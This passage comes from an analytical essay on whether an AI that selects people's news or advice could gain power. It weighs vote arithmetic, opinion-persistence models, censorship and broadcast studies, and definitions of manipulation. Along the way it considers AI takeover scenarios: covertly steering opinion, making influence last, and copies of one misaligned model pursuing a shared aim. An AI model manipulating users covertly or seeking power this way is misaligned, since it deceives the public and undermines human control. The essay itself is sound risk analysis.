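$$2 \times 0.40 \times 0.01 = 0.008$$

The margin changes by 0.8 percentage points. Whether that matters depends on the election.

| Contest | Winner's margin (points) | Would a 0.8-point change reverse it? |
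|---|---|---|
| Florida, US presidential election, 2000 | 0.01 | yes |
| Michigan, US presidential election, 2016 | 0.2 | yes |
| Pennsylvania, US presidential election, 2016 | 0.7 | yes |
| Wisconsin, US presidential election, 2016 | just under 0.8 | barely |
| Wisconsin, US presidential election, 2024 | 0.9 | no |
| UK referendum on leaving the EU, 2016 | 3.8 | no |
| US presidential election, national vote, 2020 | 4.5 | no |
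| French presidential run-off, 2022 | 17 | no |

In 2016, a push of this size towards Hillary Clinton would have changed the results in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin and made her president, if it had worked equally well in all three. In 2024, the same push towards Kamala Harris wouldn't have changed the result in any state.

No experiment has shown a feed moving votes in this way. The search experiments asked people how they would vote, mostly in an election that wasn't theirs. X's algorithm changed opinions on current issues but not party allegiance. Facebook's message in 2010 did raise turnout, but it didn't affect whom people voted for. A company could show such a message to only one side's supporters. If the company reached 40% of adults, half of them on the favoured side, and turnout was 60%, an effect as large as Facebook's would change the margin by about 0.13 points. That would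 have been enough to change the result in Florida in 2000, but not in any of the other contests in the table.

A platform's owner also can't know far in advance which elections will be close. Suppose two parties are evenly matched, and the margin between them varies across elections with a standard deviation of 5 points. Shifting the margin by 0.8 points toward one party raises its chance of winning from 50% to about 56%. Raising that chance to 95%, which would start to look like control, would take a shift of more than 8 points. The owner would then have to change the minds of about one user in ten instead of one in a hundred.

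Small shifts in the vote are more likely to matter when there are many contests. Across 100 evenly matched parliamentary seats with the same variation, a shift of 0.8 points would win a party about six more seats on average. Six seats can decide who governs when parliament is closely divided, so an owner could gain a lot from influence that falls well short of control.

### Whether the pushes last

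An owner might not need to change many minds at once, if a small push every week eventually added up. Suppose a feed moves average opinion on some question by 0.2 points a week, while news, prices and scandals move it by about 1 point a week in random directions. In symbols, if *x* is how far opinion has moved after *t* weeks,

$$x_{t+1} = (1-f)\,x_t + p + \varepsilon_t$$

Here *p* is the weekly push of 0.2, *ε* is that week's random shock, and *f* is the fraction of the accumulated movement that fades each week.

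If the effects don't fade, the push's total effect grows in proportion to time. The random shocks partly cancel each other, so their combined effect typically grows only with the square root of time. The two are equal after 25 weeks, at 5 points each, and the push's effect is larger after that. If a fifth of the remaining effect fades each week, the push can never move opinion by more than *p/f*, which is 1 point. The typical effect of the shocks levels off at about 1.7 points, so the push's effect stays smaller than the noise however long the push continues.

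| Weeks | Push, nothing fades | Typical noise, nothing fades | Push, a fifth fades weekly | Typical noise, a fifth fades weekly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.2 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| 25 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 20.0 | 10.0 | 1.0 | 1.7 |

In this model, how long the effect of each push lasts matters more than the size of the push. Doubling the push raises the limit on the total effect from 1 point to 2, while stopping the fading removes the limit. With a push of 0.2 points, the effect must fade by less than about 8% a week for the total to exceed the typical noise.

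The evidence on how the effect fades comes mostly from conversations with chatbots. Two fifths of the effect remained after a month, which means it lost roughly a fifth each week, the unfavourable case in the table. At that rate, less than a ten-thousandth would have remained after ten months, but about a seventh did. So the fading seems to slow, and a small part of the change may last.

Small influences can add up even if only a small part of each one lasts. Suppose a seventh of the effect of every push and every random shock is permanent, and the rest fades by a fifth each week. The combined effect of the pushes then exceeds that of the shocks after about 40 weeks, when it has moved opinion by 2 points, and it reaches nearly 4 points after two years. This calculation assumes that the hundredth push works as well as the first, which nobody has tested.

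Unlike a single conversation, a feed can also make its effects last by changing whom people follow. On X, people followed accounts that the algorithm had shown them, and those accounts kept appearing after the algorithm was turned off. If a feed gets someone to follow an activist, each new post by that activist renews the effect. The feed's owner would therefore do better to change whom people follow than to keep adjusting which posts they see.

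### Hit songs and false rankings

The persistence model represents the public as a single number, but people also copy each other. If they copy each other enough, a small influence at the right moment might spread by itself.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts, in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), tested how copying affects success. They built a website where 14,341 people, mostly recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Some people saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned the others to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads, so the researchers could compare which songs became popular in each.

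The same songs did better in some worlds than in others. Salganik and colleagues measured a song's quality by how well it did among people who couldn't see the download counts. The best songs rarely did badly in any world and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. One song, which Watts later used as an example, ranked 26th of 48 on quality but came first in one world and 40th in another. When the researchers made the counts more prominent by listing the songs in order of popularity, the hits became bigger and harder to predict.

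Salganik and colleagues conclude that such markets have limits on prediction "irrespective of how much skill or information one has". That seems to make it hard to steer a culture by forecasting it, but someone who controls the ranking can intervene directly. If chance early downloads can send an average song to the top, false early downloads might do the same.

In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), an experiment with 12,207 participants, Salganik and Watts reversed a popularity ranking of songs, so that the least popular song appeared to be the most popular, and then let people choose. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, but the best songs gradually recovered. The reversal also reduced the total number of downloads, probably because people who tried the supposed hits often disliked them and left. A platform that promotes things people don't want may therefore lose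 users, and some of its influence with them.

*Quantifying Social Influence in an Online Cultural Market* (Krumme, Cebrian and colleagues, 2012), a reanalysis of the 2006 data, helps explain why the good songs recovered. It found that other people's choices affected which songs someone tried, but once they had heard a song, they relied on their own taste to decide whether to download it. Political claims are harder to judge for oneself. Anyone can tell within a minute whether they like a song, but a voter may wait years to learn whether a tax cut worked, and may never be sure.

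People sometimes resist a false signal too. *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes an experiment in which Muchnik and colleagues took more than 100,000 comments on a website and gave some of them a false first vote. Comments given a positive vote attracted more positive votes. Those given a negative vote attracted more negative votes, but also enough extra positive votes to offset them. Users could correct the false negative votes only because they saw the comments and their scores, whereas few people will see a post that a feed has moved to 300th place.

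The song experiments suggest that a selector has the most power over choices that are already close. It could probably decide which of ten similar singers becomes famous. It would have much more trouble turning a song that everyone dislikes into a hit, and a takeover might require something closer to that.

### Forecasting one life

Individual lives are also hard to predict. In the Fragile Families Challenge, whose results Salganik and more than a hundred colleagues published in 2020, 160 research teams competed to predict how American children and their families would be doing when the child was 15. They had data on more than 4,000 families, with nearly 13,000 variables covering the child's life from birth to age nine. The six outcomes included school grades, eviction and whether a parent had lost a job.

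The best predictions explained about a fifth of the variation in grades and in material hardship, and about a twentieth of the variation in the other outcomes. A simple model that used four variables did almost as well. If thousands of facts about a family are of so little help in predicting its next six years, a system that has read somebody's messages may still be unable to plan that person's life.

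The contest tested long-range forecasts that could not be updated. A feed can update its predictions every day, so it doesn't need to predict at age nine what a child will want at 15. It also has data the survey didn't record, such as what the child watched at midnight. The result therefore casts doubt on elaborate plans, but much less on a system that steers people a little at a time and measures the effects.

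### Planning in a noisy world

In *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* (2022), the computer scientists Barak and Edelman use the limits of forecasting to argue against AI takeover in general. They distinguish short-term work, such as designing a bridge or writing a program, from long-term strategy, such as leading a company for a decade. People can judge a bridge design when it is finished, but they can't judge the strategy until much later. They expect AI to become far better than people at short-term work, but doubt that its intelligence would help it nearly as much with long-term strategy.

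Barak and Edelman compare strategy with weather forecasting. A powerful computer easily beats a rule of thumb at predicting tomorrow's weather, but its lead shrinks as the forecast gets longer, until the best available guess is the average for the time of year, which anyone can look up. If politics and business are like this, an AI that thinks a thousand times faster than its opponents can't see much further ahead than they can. Its opponents would also have AI for short-term work, including finding security flaws and detecting misinformation. Barak and Edelman therefore think the fair comparison is between an AI with long-term goals and people who have powerful AI tools.

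As evidence, Barak and Edelman cite tests that the Swedish army gave to recruits. Men who went on to run large companies had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above average, while future doctors had scored about 1.2. If processing information quickly were the key to leadership, they argue, the top jobs would go to people with far higher scores. This evidence is fairly weak, because companies also choose leaders for their experience, contacts and stamina, and an army test measures only some of the abilities that an AI might have.

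They are also sceptical of Bostrom's "social manipulation". They write that being cleverer than a dog only helps so much in persuading it to give up a bone. But many owners get the bone by offering chicken, which the dog wants more. This suggests that resources may matter more than eloquence.

Resources also weaken the argument from noise. Money, computers and allies are useful in almost any future, so a system could collect them without knowing what it would later need them for, just as someone can start saving at 25 without predicting her expenses at 60. A commenter on the essay made a different objection, that an AI would have to find only one long-range plan that worked.

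### Steering without forecasting

The most direct reply to Barak and Edelman is that a controller with feedback doesn't need to predict far ahead. A driver can get from London to Edinburgh without predicting the wind, because she sees when the car drifts and turns the wheel to correct it.

Feedback can work even in chaotic systems, where tiny differences grow so fast that long forecasts fail. *Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that small adjustments could bring such a system into a regular rhythm, even without equations describing it. An encyclopedia article of the same title (Ott, 2006) explains the method. The controller waits until the system comes close to the desired motion, then nudges it the rest of the way. The motion is unstable, so the system soon drifts away and the controller nudges it again. Researchers have done this with lasers, chemical reactions and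 heart tissue.

Chaos can even make steering easier. In 1982 NASA wanted to send a spacecraft to a comet that would arrive in 1985. A new launch would be expensive, but NASA already had a probe in space with a little fuel left. The pull of the Earth and Moon made the probe's path extremely sensitive to small changes, so engineers could use that fuel to guide it through a series of loops, past the Moon and out to the comet. *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the ‘‘butterfly effect’’) to direct trajectories* (Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues, 1992) later reported steering a chaotic system in the laboratory in a similar way.

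If a society worked this way, a well-timed story could have as much effect as a huge campaign. But the same sensitivity would also magnify the effects of events the controller failed to notice. If effects double every week, the effect of a push grows about a thousandfold in ten weeks, and so does the effect of an unnoticed quarrel between two senators. NASA knew the laws of gravity and could measure the probe's position very precisely. Nobody has equations like that for public opinion, and people, unlike a spacecraft, can change their behavior when they read about the plan.

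These methods also steer a system only to states it can already reach. Ott notes that holding a system in a state that isn't part of its natural behaviour may take large forces. A country that regularly swings between two parties might be easy to tip towards either one, but that doesn't mean anyone could tip it into handing its government to an AI.

The controller also needs to measure opinions precisely enough to detect small changes. An ordinary poll of 1,000 people has a typical error of about 1.6 points, so it couldn't detect a push of 0.2 points. A controller comparing two groups would need about a million people in each to detect a push that small reliably. Large platforms have enough users, but most of them don't answer surveys, so the controller would have to infer their opinions from what they like, follow and write. An assistant might have an advantage, because people often tell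 it what they think.

Even if a system could measure opinion perfectly, its weak influence would still be a problem. If random events typically move opinion by 1 point a week and a feed can move it by at most 0.2 points, offsetting one ordinary week would take five weeks, and five more shocks would occur in that time. Feedback helps a system choose which way to push, but it doesn't make the push stronger. The system would have to find larger effects, perhaps by concentrating on the few people whose decisions matter most or by waiting for moments when opinion is unusually easy to change.

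To prevent this, Rosenberg proposes banning AI agents from using people's real-time reactions to make their persuasion more effective. The ban would be easier to apply to his hypothetical case of the couple in the coffeehouse than to an ordinary feed, which uses people's reactions to decide what they see next and may persuade them only by accident.

### Rival selectors and shared models

Nobody selects everything that people see. A platform that reaches 40% of voters may have a rival that reaches 30% and favours the other candidate. If each persuades one in a hundred of its users to switch to its candidate, the margin moves by 0.2 points, compared with 0.8 if there were no rival. Even a dominant platform would have to compete with television, newspapers and relatives, whose combined influence is probably much greater.

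In a comment on the essay he wrote with Barak, Edelman suggests that the methods people use to restrain each other, including coordination and deterrence, could also stop a misaligned AI, as long as the AI is not much more capable than the people and systems opposing it.

Rivals' effects also don't cancel out if they have separate audiences. Suppose conservatives use one feed and liberals another, and each feed pushes its users further the way they already lean. The national vote margin might hardly move, while the two groups end up further apart. That could make a country much harder to govern without giving anyone control of it.

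Competition among AI assistants protects people only if the assistants have different biases. Suppose 100 assistants have equal numbers of users, and each shifts its own users' opinion on some question by about 1 point in a random direction. The shifts mostly cancel, so the overall shift is typically about 0.1 points. If all 100 run on the same underlying model and share its bias, the overall shift is the full 1 point, even though users would still seem to have 100 choices.

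The most plausible way for small influences to line up without a conspiracy is for many products to share one model. Companies often build products on somebody else's model, so one bias could reach people through a search engine, a homework helper and an office assistant at once. If the model were misaligned, its copies could all pursue the same aim without communicating. But each company adds its own instructions and training, which could weaken the bias or even reverse it. A shared bias would also be easier to look for, because testers could examine one model instead of a hundred.

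## What rulers and broadcasters have achieved by controlling information

Anyone who chooses what people see has limited influence, because people have other sources, each message has a small effect, and the effects fade. Some governments have removed most of these limits by taking over television stations and blocking foreign websites for decades. Their record is the closest available evidence on whether controlling information can win or hold power.

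### Why rulers depend on opinion

In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume asked why the many so easily let the few govern them. He concluded that because the governed could always overpower their rulers, rulers "have nothing to support them but opinion".

David Hume thought that even tyrants depend on opinion. A sultan of Egypt might drive his subjects like animals, but he had to win over the mamelukes, the soldiers who enforced his rule. One man's strength doesn't reach far, and the rest of his power depends on what people think of him, or on what they suppose other people think.

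A guard who despises the emperor may still obey if he expects the other guards to obey. A ruler can therefore survive without being much liked, as long as people expect each other to obey. But this kind of support can collapse quickly. On 21 December 1989, people in a Bucharest crowd began booing Nicolae Ceaușescu during a speech that state television was showing live. His government had controlled Romania's media for more than twenty years. He fled the next day, and soldiers shot him on Christmas Day.

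Hume's argument seems to support the fear that an AI could gain control through information alone, because whoever controlled opinion would also control a ruler's guards. But he also thought that people were strongly attached to the governments they were used to, and that rewards, fear and affection could only add to the authority of someone who already had a recognised claim to it. An AI would have no such claim, so it would probably have to work through people who did.

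Hume also thought influence could run out. The British crown had great influence over parliamentary elections, which took place every seven years. But if it had to win people over for every vote in between, he wrote, no amount of skill, popularity or money could sustain that influence.

### Dictators who prefer good publicity

*Informational Autocrats* (Guriev and Treisman, 2019) argues that many recent dictators have stayed in power mainly by managing the news. It contrasts rulers such as Stalin, who terrorised people openly, with newer ones such as Alberto Fujimori in Peru and Lee Kuan Yew in Singapore. The newer kind hold elections, allow some opposition and try to convince the public that they govern well.

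Their model is a game between a ruler, a small informed elite and the general public. The elite knows whether the ruler is competent, but the public has to guess from its living standards and from what it hears. If the public decides that the ruler is incompetent, it overthrows him. He can spend money on propaganda, on censorship or on buying the elite's silence, but this leaves less for living standards, which people can judge for themselves.

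A simplified version with invented numbers shows why such a ruler would want to hide his censorship. Suppose half of all rulers are competent, and journalists would expose every incompetent one if they could. An incompetent ruler manages to silence them with probability *c*. Someone who hears no criticism should then estimate the chance that the ruler is competent as

$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5\,c} = \frac{1}{1+c}$$

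The ruler gains most when he censors heavily but people believe he doesn't. If they think censorship rarely succeeds (*c* = 0.1), hearing no criticism makes them 91% confident in him. If they think it nearly always succeeds (*c* = 0.9), they are only 53% confident, barely more than before.

Guriev and Treisman found some support for this in Gallup surveys from more than 120 countries between 2006 and 2017. They treated people who had completed higher education as the informed elite. In countries with a free press, graduates and non-graduates gave similar answers when asked whether the media had a lot of freedom. In the most censored countries, non-graduates were nearly 8 percentage points more likely to say yes. Graduates also approved of their leaders less than non-graduates did in authoritarian states, but more in well-established democracies.

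These gaps fit the theory, but fear might explain part of them. If graduates in a dictatorship are less afraid of an interviewer than farm workers are, they will criticise the government more often even if both groups privately hold the same opinion. Eight points is also a modest gap for a theory in which only the elite knows the truth.

In Guriev and Treisman's records of leaders who held power for at least five years in non-democracies, more recent leaders used less violence. The share averaging more than ten political killings a year fell from 62% of those who took office in the 1980s to 28% of those who took office in the 2000s. The share who ever held more than a thousand political prisoners fell from 59% for the 1970s group to 16% for the 2000s group. Human rights groups now detect more abuses than they used to, so better reporting can't explain the decline.

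One objection is that these rulers still rely on police and courts to control the news. Lee Kuan Yew punished journalists with ruinous lawsuits, and other rulers have charged opponents with offences such as illegal elk hunting. An editor who drops a story because he's afraid of bankruptcy or prison hasn't been persuaded of anything. A dictator may also need to kill fewer people because the public remembers what happened to earlier protesters. To account for this, Guriev and Treisman averaged the killings over each leader's whole time in office.

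Guriev and Treisman never claimed that repression had ended, and police are among the tools that the ruler can pay for in their formal model (*A theory of informational autocracy*, 2020). But they argue that visible violence now harms rulers because it spoils the image of a capable leader. They cite 46 cases between 1989 and 2011 in which a government killed more than 25 people while suppressing an unarmed protest. The killings led to more protest in 30% of cases and to defections from the security forces in 17%, so in most cases neither happened.

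Some of these rulers have returned to open force when publicity stopped being enough. Turkey detained tens of thousands of people after the attempted coup of 2016. Russia, one of Guriev and Treisman's main examples, made it a crime to spread "false information" about its army after invading Ukraine in 2022, and detained thousands of protesters. The record mostly shows that managing information lets a ruler use less violence while violence remains possible. We can't learn from it how long someone without police would stay in power.

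Rulers and broadcasters also have difficulty misleading people about things they experience directly. State television can blame foreigners for a recession, but it can't hide job losses from the workers who were laid off.

### Censorship by inconvenience

China's government relies on police much more openly than Singapore's, yet its internet censorship is easy to get around. People can reach blocked sites with a virtual private network (VPN), a tool that hides which sites they visit. Some VPNs were free in the mid-2010s, and others cost up to about $25 a month. Perhaps 3% of Chinese internet users regularly paid for one.

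In her book *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts argued that most censorship in China works through inconvenience, which she calls friction. A page loads slowly, a search leaves out some results, or a reader needs an extra tool to open an article. A determined reader can get past all of these obstacles, but most people read something else instead, and they may not know they have encountered censorship.

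Making websites harder to reach works badly when people already want to use them. When the Chinese government suddenly blocked Instagram in September 2014, many users got VPNs to reach it again and then looked at other blocked websites for the first time. A government avoids this problem if it blocks only foreign newspapers that few people want to read.

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when censorship becomes much easier to bypass. They recruited about 1,800 students at two universities in Beijing, most of them at one of the best in the country, and set aside 331 who already used a tool to bypass censorship. They then gave 963 randomly chosen students a free 18-month subscription to one of the best tools available, which took less than a minute to set up.

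Some of these students got only the tool, and just 55% of them ever activated it. Ignored emails from the researchers don't explain the low rate, because 86% of the students who won a free account on a Chinese video service activated it within a week. Even among the students who actively used the tool, fewer than 5% regularly visited foreign news sites. They used it for Google, YouTube and Facebook instead.

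The researchers encouraged the other 650 to read foreign news. For two months they sent newsletters about blocked news sites, but the newsletters had no visible effect. For the next two months they sent four quizzes, each paying $2.50 for answers that students could find on the front page of the Chinese edition of the New York Times. Students who had activated the tool began spending about 5.6 minutes a week on the paper's site.

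The encouraged group kept reading the newspaper after the payments stopped, and read more in weeks when it covered stories that Chinese media had left out. When the free subscription ended more than a year later, 23% of the group paid to renew it.

Their opinions changed too. Chen and Yang found that the students' trust in the central government was about 1.6 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 10, than that of students who hadn't read foreign news. The encouraged students also knew more about censored events and expected China's economy to grow more slowly. Across all outcomes, the typical encouraged student moved from the 47th percentile of the whole sample to the 55th. This shift is about 0.2 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for seven weeks of X's algorithm, though the Beijing measure includes knowledge as well as opinions.

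They became more likely to plan on leaving China, but no more likely to protest. The share who intended to apply to graduate schools abroad rose by 13.5 percentage points from about 21%. A quarter of the original participants had dropped out by the final survey, and students at an elite university may differ from other Chinese citizens. But if even these students didn't look for foreign news when it was free, it seems unlikely that many others would.

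The students seem to have thought that foreign news would add little to what they already knew. As Yang told the American Economic Association, "We need to tell people where to look." Fear doesn't explain their behavior well, because a quiz paying $2.50 was enough to overcome whatever was stopping them. Ignorance of censorship doesn't explain it either, since fewer than 1% of the students said they were unaware of it.

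This weakens the simple version of Guriev and Treisman's theory, in which censorship has to stay secret. The students knew about the censorship but underestimated how much they were missing. When some of them learned that the government had just blocked The Economist, they spent more time reading it, so learning of a specific act of censorship made them curious in a way that knowing about censorship in general had not.

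What the students learned also spread slowly. Roommates of students who read foreign news and knew about a censored event were 12.7 percentage points more likely to know about it themselves. Chen and Yang calculated that this was too little to inform the whole student body, even if many more students got free access. But if everyone were also encouraged to read foreign news, enough students would do so for the news to reach nearly everybody. This kind of censorship can therefore last for years, yet could still fail if people had both free access and encouragement to use it.

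Roberts also describes flooding, in which a government buries unwelcome news under other material. In 2017 she, Gary King and Jennifer Pan used leaked emails from a local propaganda office to estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year. The people who wrote the comments mostly avoided arguments and instead praised the country or changed the subject, often in bursts when a protest seemed possible. We can't learn from the emails how many people the posts distracted.

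### What broadcasters have changed

Where governments don't control the media, researchers can sometimes measure how a single broadcaster affected votes. In *The Fox News effect*, DellaVigna and Kaplan (2007) studied the spread of Fox News, a conservative channel that cable companies in about a fifth of US towns added between 1996 and 2000. After accounting for differences such as population, they found little apparent pattern in which towns got the channel. Across 9,256 towns, the Republican share of the presidential vote rose by 0.4 to 0.7 percentage points more where Fox News had arrived than where it hadn't.

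Most people in those towns didn't watch the channel, so its effect on its viewers was larger than its effect on the town's vote. If a town's vote moves by half a point and one voter in ten watches, the channel has changed the votes of 5% of its viewers, or 25% if only one in fifty watches. Measures of Fox's audience varied widely, so DellaVigna and Kaplan estimated that it had persuaded between 3% and 28% of its viewers to vote Republican. In a later chapter, *The Political Impact of Media Bias*, their main estimate was 4% to 8%.

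Either figure is large for one channel among dozens. But DellaVigna and Kaplan say the effect might be temporary, because voters may take a channel's reports at face value until they learn that it is biased and start to discount them.

Martin and Yurukoglu (2017) used cable channel numbers, which are closer to a feed's ranking. People watch a channel more when it has a low number, presumably because they reach it sooner as they flick through. Moving Fox to a somewhat lower number added about two and a half minutes of viewing a week. Martin and Yurukoglu estimated that this raised the Republican vote by about 0.3 points among the people who watched the extra minutes. So changing a channel's place in a list, without changing what it broadcasts, seems to have changed some votes.

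To test the effect of switching channels, the political scientists David Broockman and Joshua Kalla paid about 300 regular Fox viewers $15 an hour in September 2020 to watch CNN, a more liberal channel, for up to seven hours a week. After a month, these viewers were about five points more likely than a comparison group to believe that people suffer from long Covid, and about seven points more likely to support voting by post. They also became more likely to think that Fox would not report it if Donald Trump did something bad. Broockman and Kalla attributed much of the effect to what each channel chose to leave out.

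When the payments stopped, most of the Fox viewers went back to Fox, and within about two months most of the changes had faded. But the Beijing students kept reading, perhaps because they had found something they'd never had, while the Fox viewers had always been able to watch CNN and preferred not to.

In Rwanda in 1994, extremists from the Hutu majority murdered at least half a million people, most of them Tutsi. The radio station RTLM urged them on, sometimes naming people to kill. Hills blocked its signal in some villages but not in others nearby, so the economist David Yanagizawa-Drott (2014) compared how many people from each village were later prosecuted. He estimated that the broadcasts caused about 10% of the participation in the violence, or some 51,000 perpetrators. His estimate for organised militia violence was higher, at nearly a third, partly because killing spread from villages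 with good reception to their neighbours.

Other researchers dispute this. Scott Straus, a political scientist who interviewed convicted killers, had found that most described being recruited face to face by local officials, armed men or neighbours. He thought the radio mainly emboldened extremists and reinforced what recruiters said in person. Gordon Danning later questioned whether RTLM had contributed meaningfully, partly because the estimate depends on where people could receive the signal, and nobody knows who was listening.

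Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that radio broadcasts led about 51,000 people to take part in the Rwandan genocide, which is a horrifying number. But even if the estimate is right, about nine tenths of the participation would have happened without the station. The station also had the support of an army, militias and local officials who could punish people for refusing, so the case is poor evidence for what broadcasts alone could do.

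### How far an AI resembles a ruler

A ruler with a captive press has advantages that an AI would lack, most obviously the power to close other newspapers. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, paid some Peruvian television stations more than a million dollars to slant their coverage. In September 2000, a small cable channel that he hadn't paid broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman. Two days later Fujimori announced new elections, and by November he was out of office. An AI working through one company's products would face many channels it didn't control, as well as other AIs.

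The Beijing experiment suggests that an AI that selects people's news might not need to silence rival sources. Those sources limit its influence only if people use them, and most of the students didn't, even when the sources were free. Someone who gets the news from an assistant could open a newspaper instead, just as the students could open the New York Times. But these students had grown up with censorship and a government that disparaged Western media, which may have taught them to expect little from foreign news. People who already use several sources would probably be harder to limit to one.

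A ruler who fails to persuade the public can also use force and arrest his critics. An AI in that situation would have to rely on people willing to protect it, and the company running it could switch it off.

A president is also a public figure. People can admire him, vote for him and obey his orders because he holds an office, but they can blame him when bread gets expensive. An AI that worked unnoticed inside a search engine would escape that blame, but it would gain none of the authority that Hume thought a ruler needed.

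An AI assistant could do some things that no propaganda ministry can. A broadcast gives a professor and a farmer the same message, and Guriev and Treisman's figures suggest that the professor is less likely to believe it. An assistant could give each of them a different account of the same recession and answer their doubts within seconds. It could also reach them through several products that seemed unrelated. This is less alarming because tailoring messages has had weak results in persuasion experiments. People can also compare what they've heard, though the students in Beijing passed on rather little, even to their roommates.

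Nearly all this evidence comes from rulers who already had power, so it is better evidence of how people hold power than of how they win it. The closest example of a private citizen who controlled what people saw and then won national power is probably Silvio Berlusconi, who owned Italy's three largest commercial television channels. He announced in January 1994 that he was entering politics and won the election in March. Later research found that people who had received his channels early, when they showed only entertainment, were more likely to vote for him. But he was also famous and rich, the old governing parties had just collapsed in a corruption scandal, and he needed allies to form a government. One ally deserted him that December and he had to resign, though he still owned all three channels.

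## Whether people would notice

Everyone in Italy knew that Berlusconi owned three television channels, so his opponents could warn voters about it. Premise 4 is about influence that people don't know about or discover too late to undo. Critics usually call such influence manipulation, and European law now bans some of it under that name. But philosophers disagree about what manipulation is, and on some definitions a feed can't manipulate anyone.

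### What counts as manipulation

In *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence. They contrast it with persuasion and coercion, using the example of a car dealer who wants her staff to work later in summer. She can argue that shoppers stay out longer on summer evenings, so the staff would earn more commission. She can offer overtime pay, or threaten to fire anyone who goes home. The threat leaves them little choice, but they still know why they are at work. If she secretly put the showroom clock back an hour, they would also stay late, but without deciding to.

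On this account, influence can be manipulative even if it is truthful and good for the person. Susser and colleagues imagine someone who worries about his weight and agrees that he shouldn't drink tonight. His friends secretly arrange to share accurate articles about the calories in alcohol where he will see them, and he stays sober. They have manipulated him, because he doesn't know that they chose what he read to influence him. Parading martinis in front of him would have been unkind but not manipulative, because he would have known what they were doing.

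Plenty of manipulation is done openly, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a teenager who nags a parent for a new phone. The parent can see both the nagging and the reason for it. Guilt trips and peer pressure are often just as open.

Manipulation could also be defined as influence that bypasses reason. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as people imagine, with a message to drink Coke flashing past too quickly to notice and the viewer buying one without thinking. But flattery and guilt give people something to think about, so this definition would exclude most of what we ordinarily call manipulation. Widening it to any influence that isn't strictly rational would make it too broad, because it would then include dressing up for a job interview.

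A third account treats manipulation as tricking people into false beliefs, unsuitable emotions or misplaced attention, such as dwelling on something that hardly matters to the choice they face. This account fits feeds better because ranking works largely by directing attention.

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates four things that a definition of manipulation might include. There is an incentive if influencing people would raise the system's reward in training, as creating snooker fans did for the video app. There is intent if the system acts on that incentive systematically, as though it had planned to. Covertness is how unaware people are of what the system is doing to them. Harm means they end up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

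Harm is difficult to establish because it depends on how people would have turned out without the feed. The alternative could be a chronological feed, a competitor's feed or no social media at all. But a definition that ignores harm and counts all deliberate influence is too broad. It would include a program that picks maths exercises, whose purpose is to change what students believe about maths.

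Whether a machine can manipulate anyone may depend on whether manipulation requires intent. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that the standard accounts require a manipulative intention or attitude, and that in many cases of algorithmic curation nobody can find one. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the aims of the designers, the product or the user could substitute for intent, as could foreseeable effects, as in negligence law.

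Carroll and colleagues instead suggest changing the situation and seeing whether the system adapts its behaviour in a way that keeps its influence. If the video app's viewers stopped becoming snooker fans, and the app began showing them darts, it would look as though the app had been aiming for fans all along. This seems the most useful approach for premise 4. A user who misses a bias is no better informed if it was accidental, but a system that plans may find another way to influence people when someone blocks the first.

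### Some hard cases

Suppose a feed leaves out a true report that a local hospital concealed an outbreak of infection. Every post the user sees is accurate, and he reasons sensibly from them, so the feed hasn't bypassed his reason. Whether the omission counts as hidden influence depends on why the report is missing. If the ranker left it out because it predicted few clicks, nobody was trying to influence him, but if the feed's owner also owns the hospital, somebody probably was. The user's screen looks the same in both cases, so he can't tell from it which one he is in.

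Carroll and colleagues point out that true statements can manipulate people too. Someone who wants to stop a friend from flying can tell him about real, recent plane crashes. A platform might reply that it has to put something first, so nobody can blame it for the order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer. Passengers on a crowded subway train can't avoid bumping into each other, but that doesn't excuse a man who deliberately bumps his rival for a job out the door as it closes.

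A user can see that an assistant is praising her and may recognise the praise as flattery. She can't see the reason for it, which may be that earlier users gave similar replies a thumbs up. This makes it hard to say whether the influence is hidden. The case is clearer on the trickery account, because the assistant has given her a false belief if she concludes that a poor business plan is brilliant. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) seems right to treat covertness as a useful but unreliable sign of manipulation.

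Suppose a ranking favours accurate posts about vaccines and quitting smoking, and nearly all users would approve of it if asked. On Susser's account, it manipulates them as long as they don't know about it, just as the friends did with their articles, though it doesn't on a definition that requires harm. The platform could settle the matter by announcing the ranking and letting people turn it off. If the platform didn't want to announce the ranking because users might object, that would be a good reason to doubt that they would approve.

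### What users can see

Some people don't know that software selects the posts they see. In a 2015 paper, Motahhare Eslami and colleagues studied 40 Facebook users and found that more than half were unaware of it. Some had blamed their friends when the feed hid posts from them. Far more people know about algorithms today, but someone can know that a feed filters posts without knowing which ones are missing.

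In the experiment that moved hostile posts up or down people's X feeds, 74.2% of participants said afterwards that they hadn't noticed any impact on their experience. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because Piccardi and colleagues report the figure across all conditions, apparently including the control groups, who had nothing to notice. The other participants guessed at changes that nobody had made. The experiment also had no measurable effect on how often people visited X, liked posts or shared them, so an engineer who monitored only those numbers would probably have missed the change too.

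Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour doesn't help much. Carroll and colleagues warn that the question itself can prompt them to say yes.

Every subscriber to a printed newspaper gets the same pages, so if the paper puts a hospital story on page 30, a rival paper can point it out. Two neighbours with personal feeds expect to see different things, so a difference between their screens proves very little. If only one of them saw the hospital story, the other may just follow fewer local accounts.

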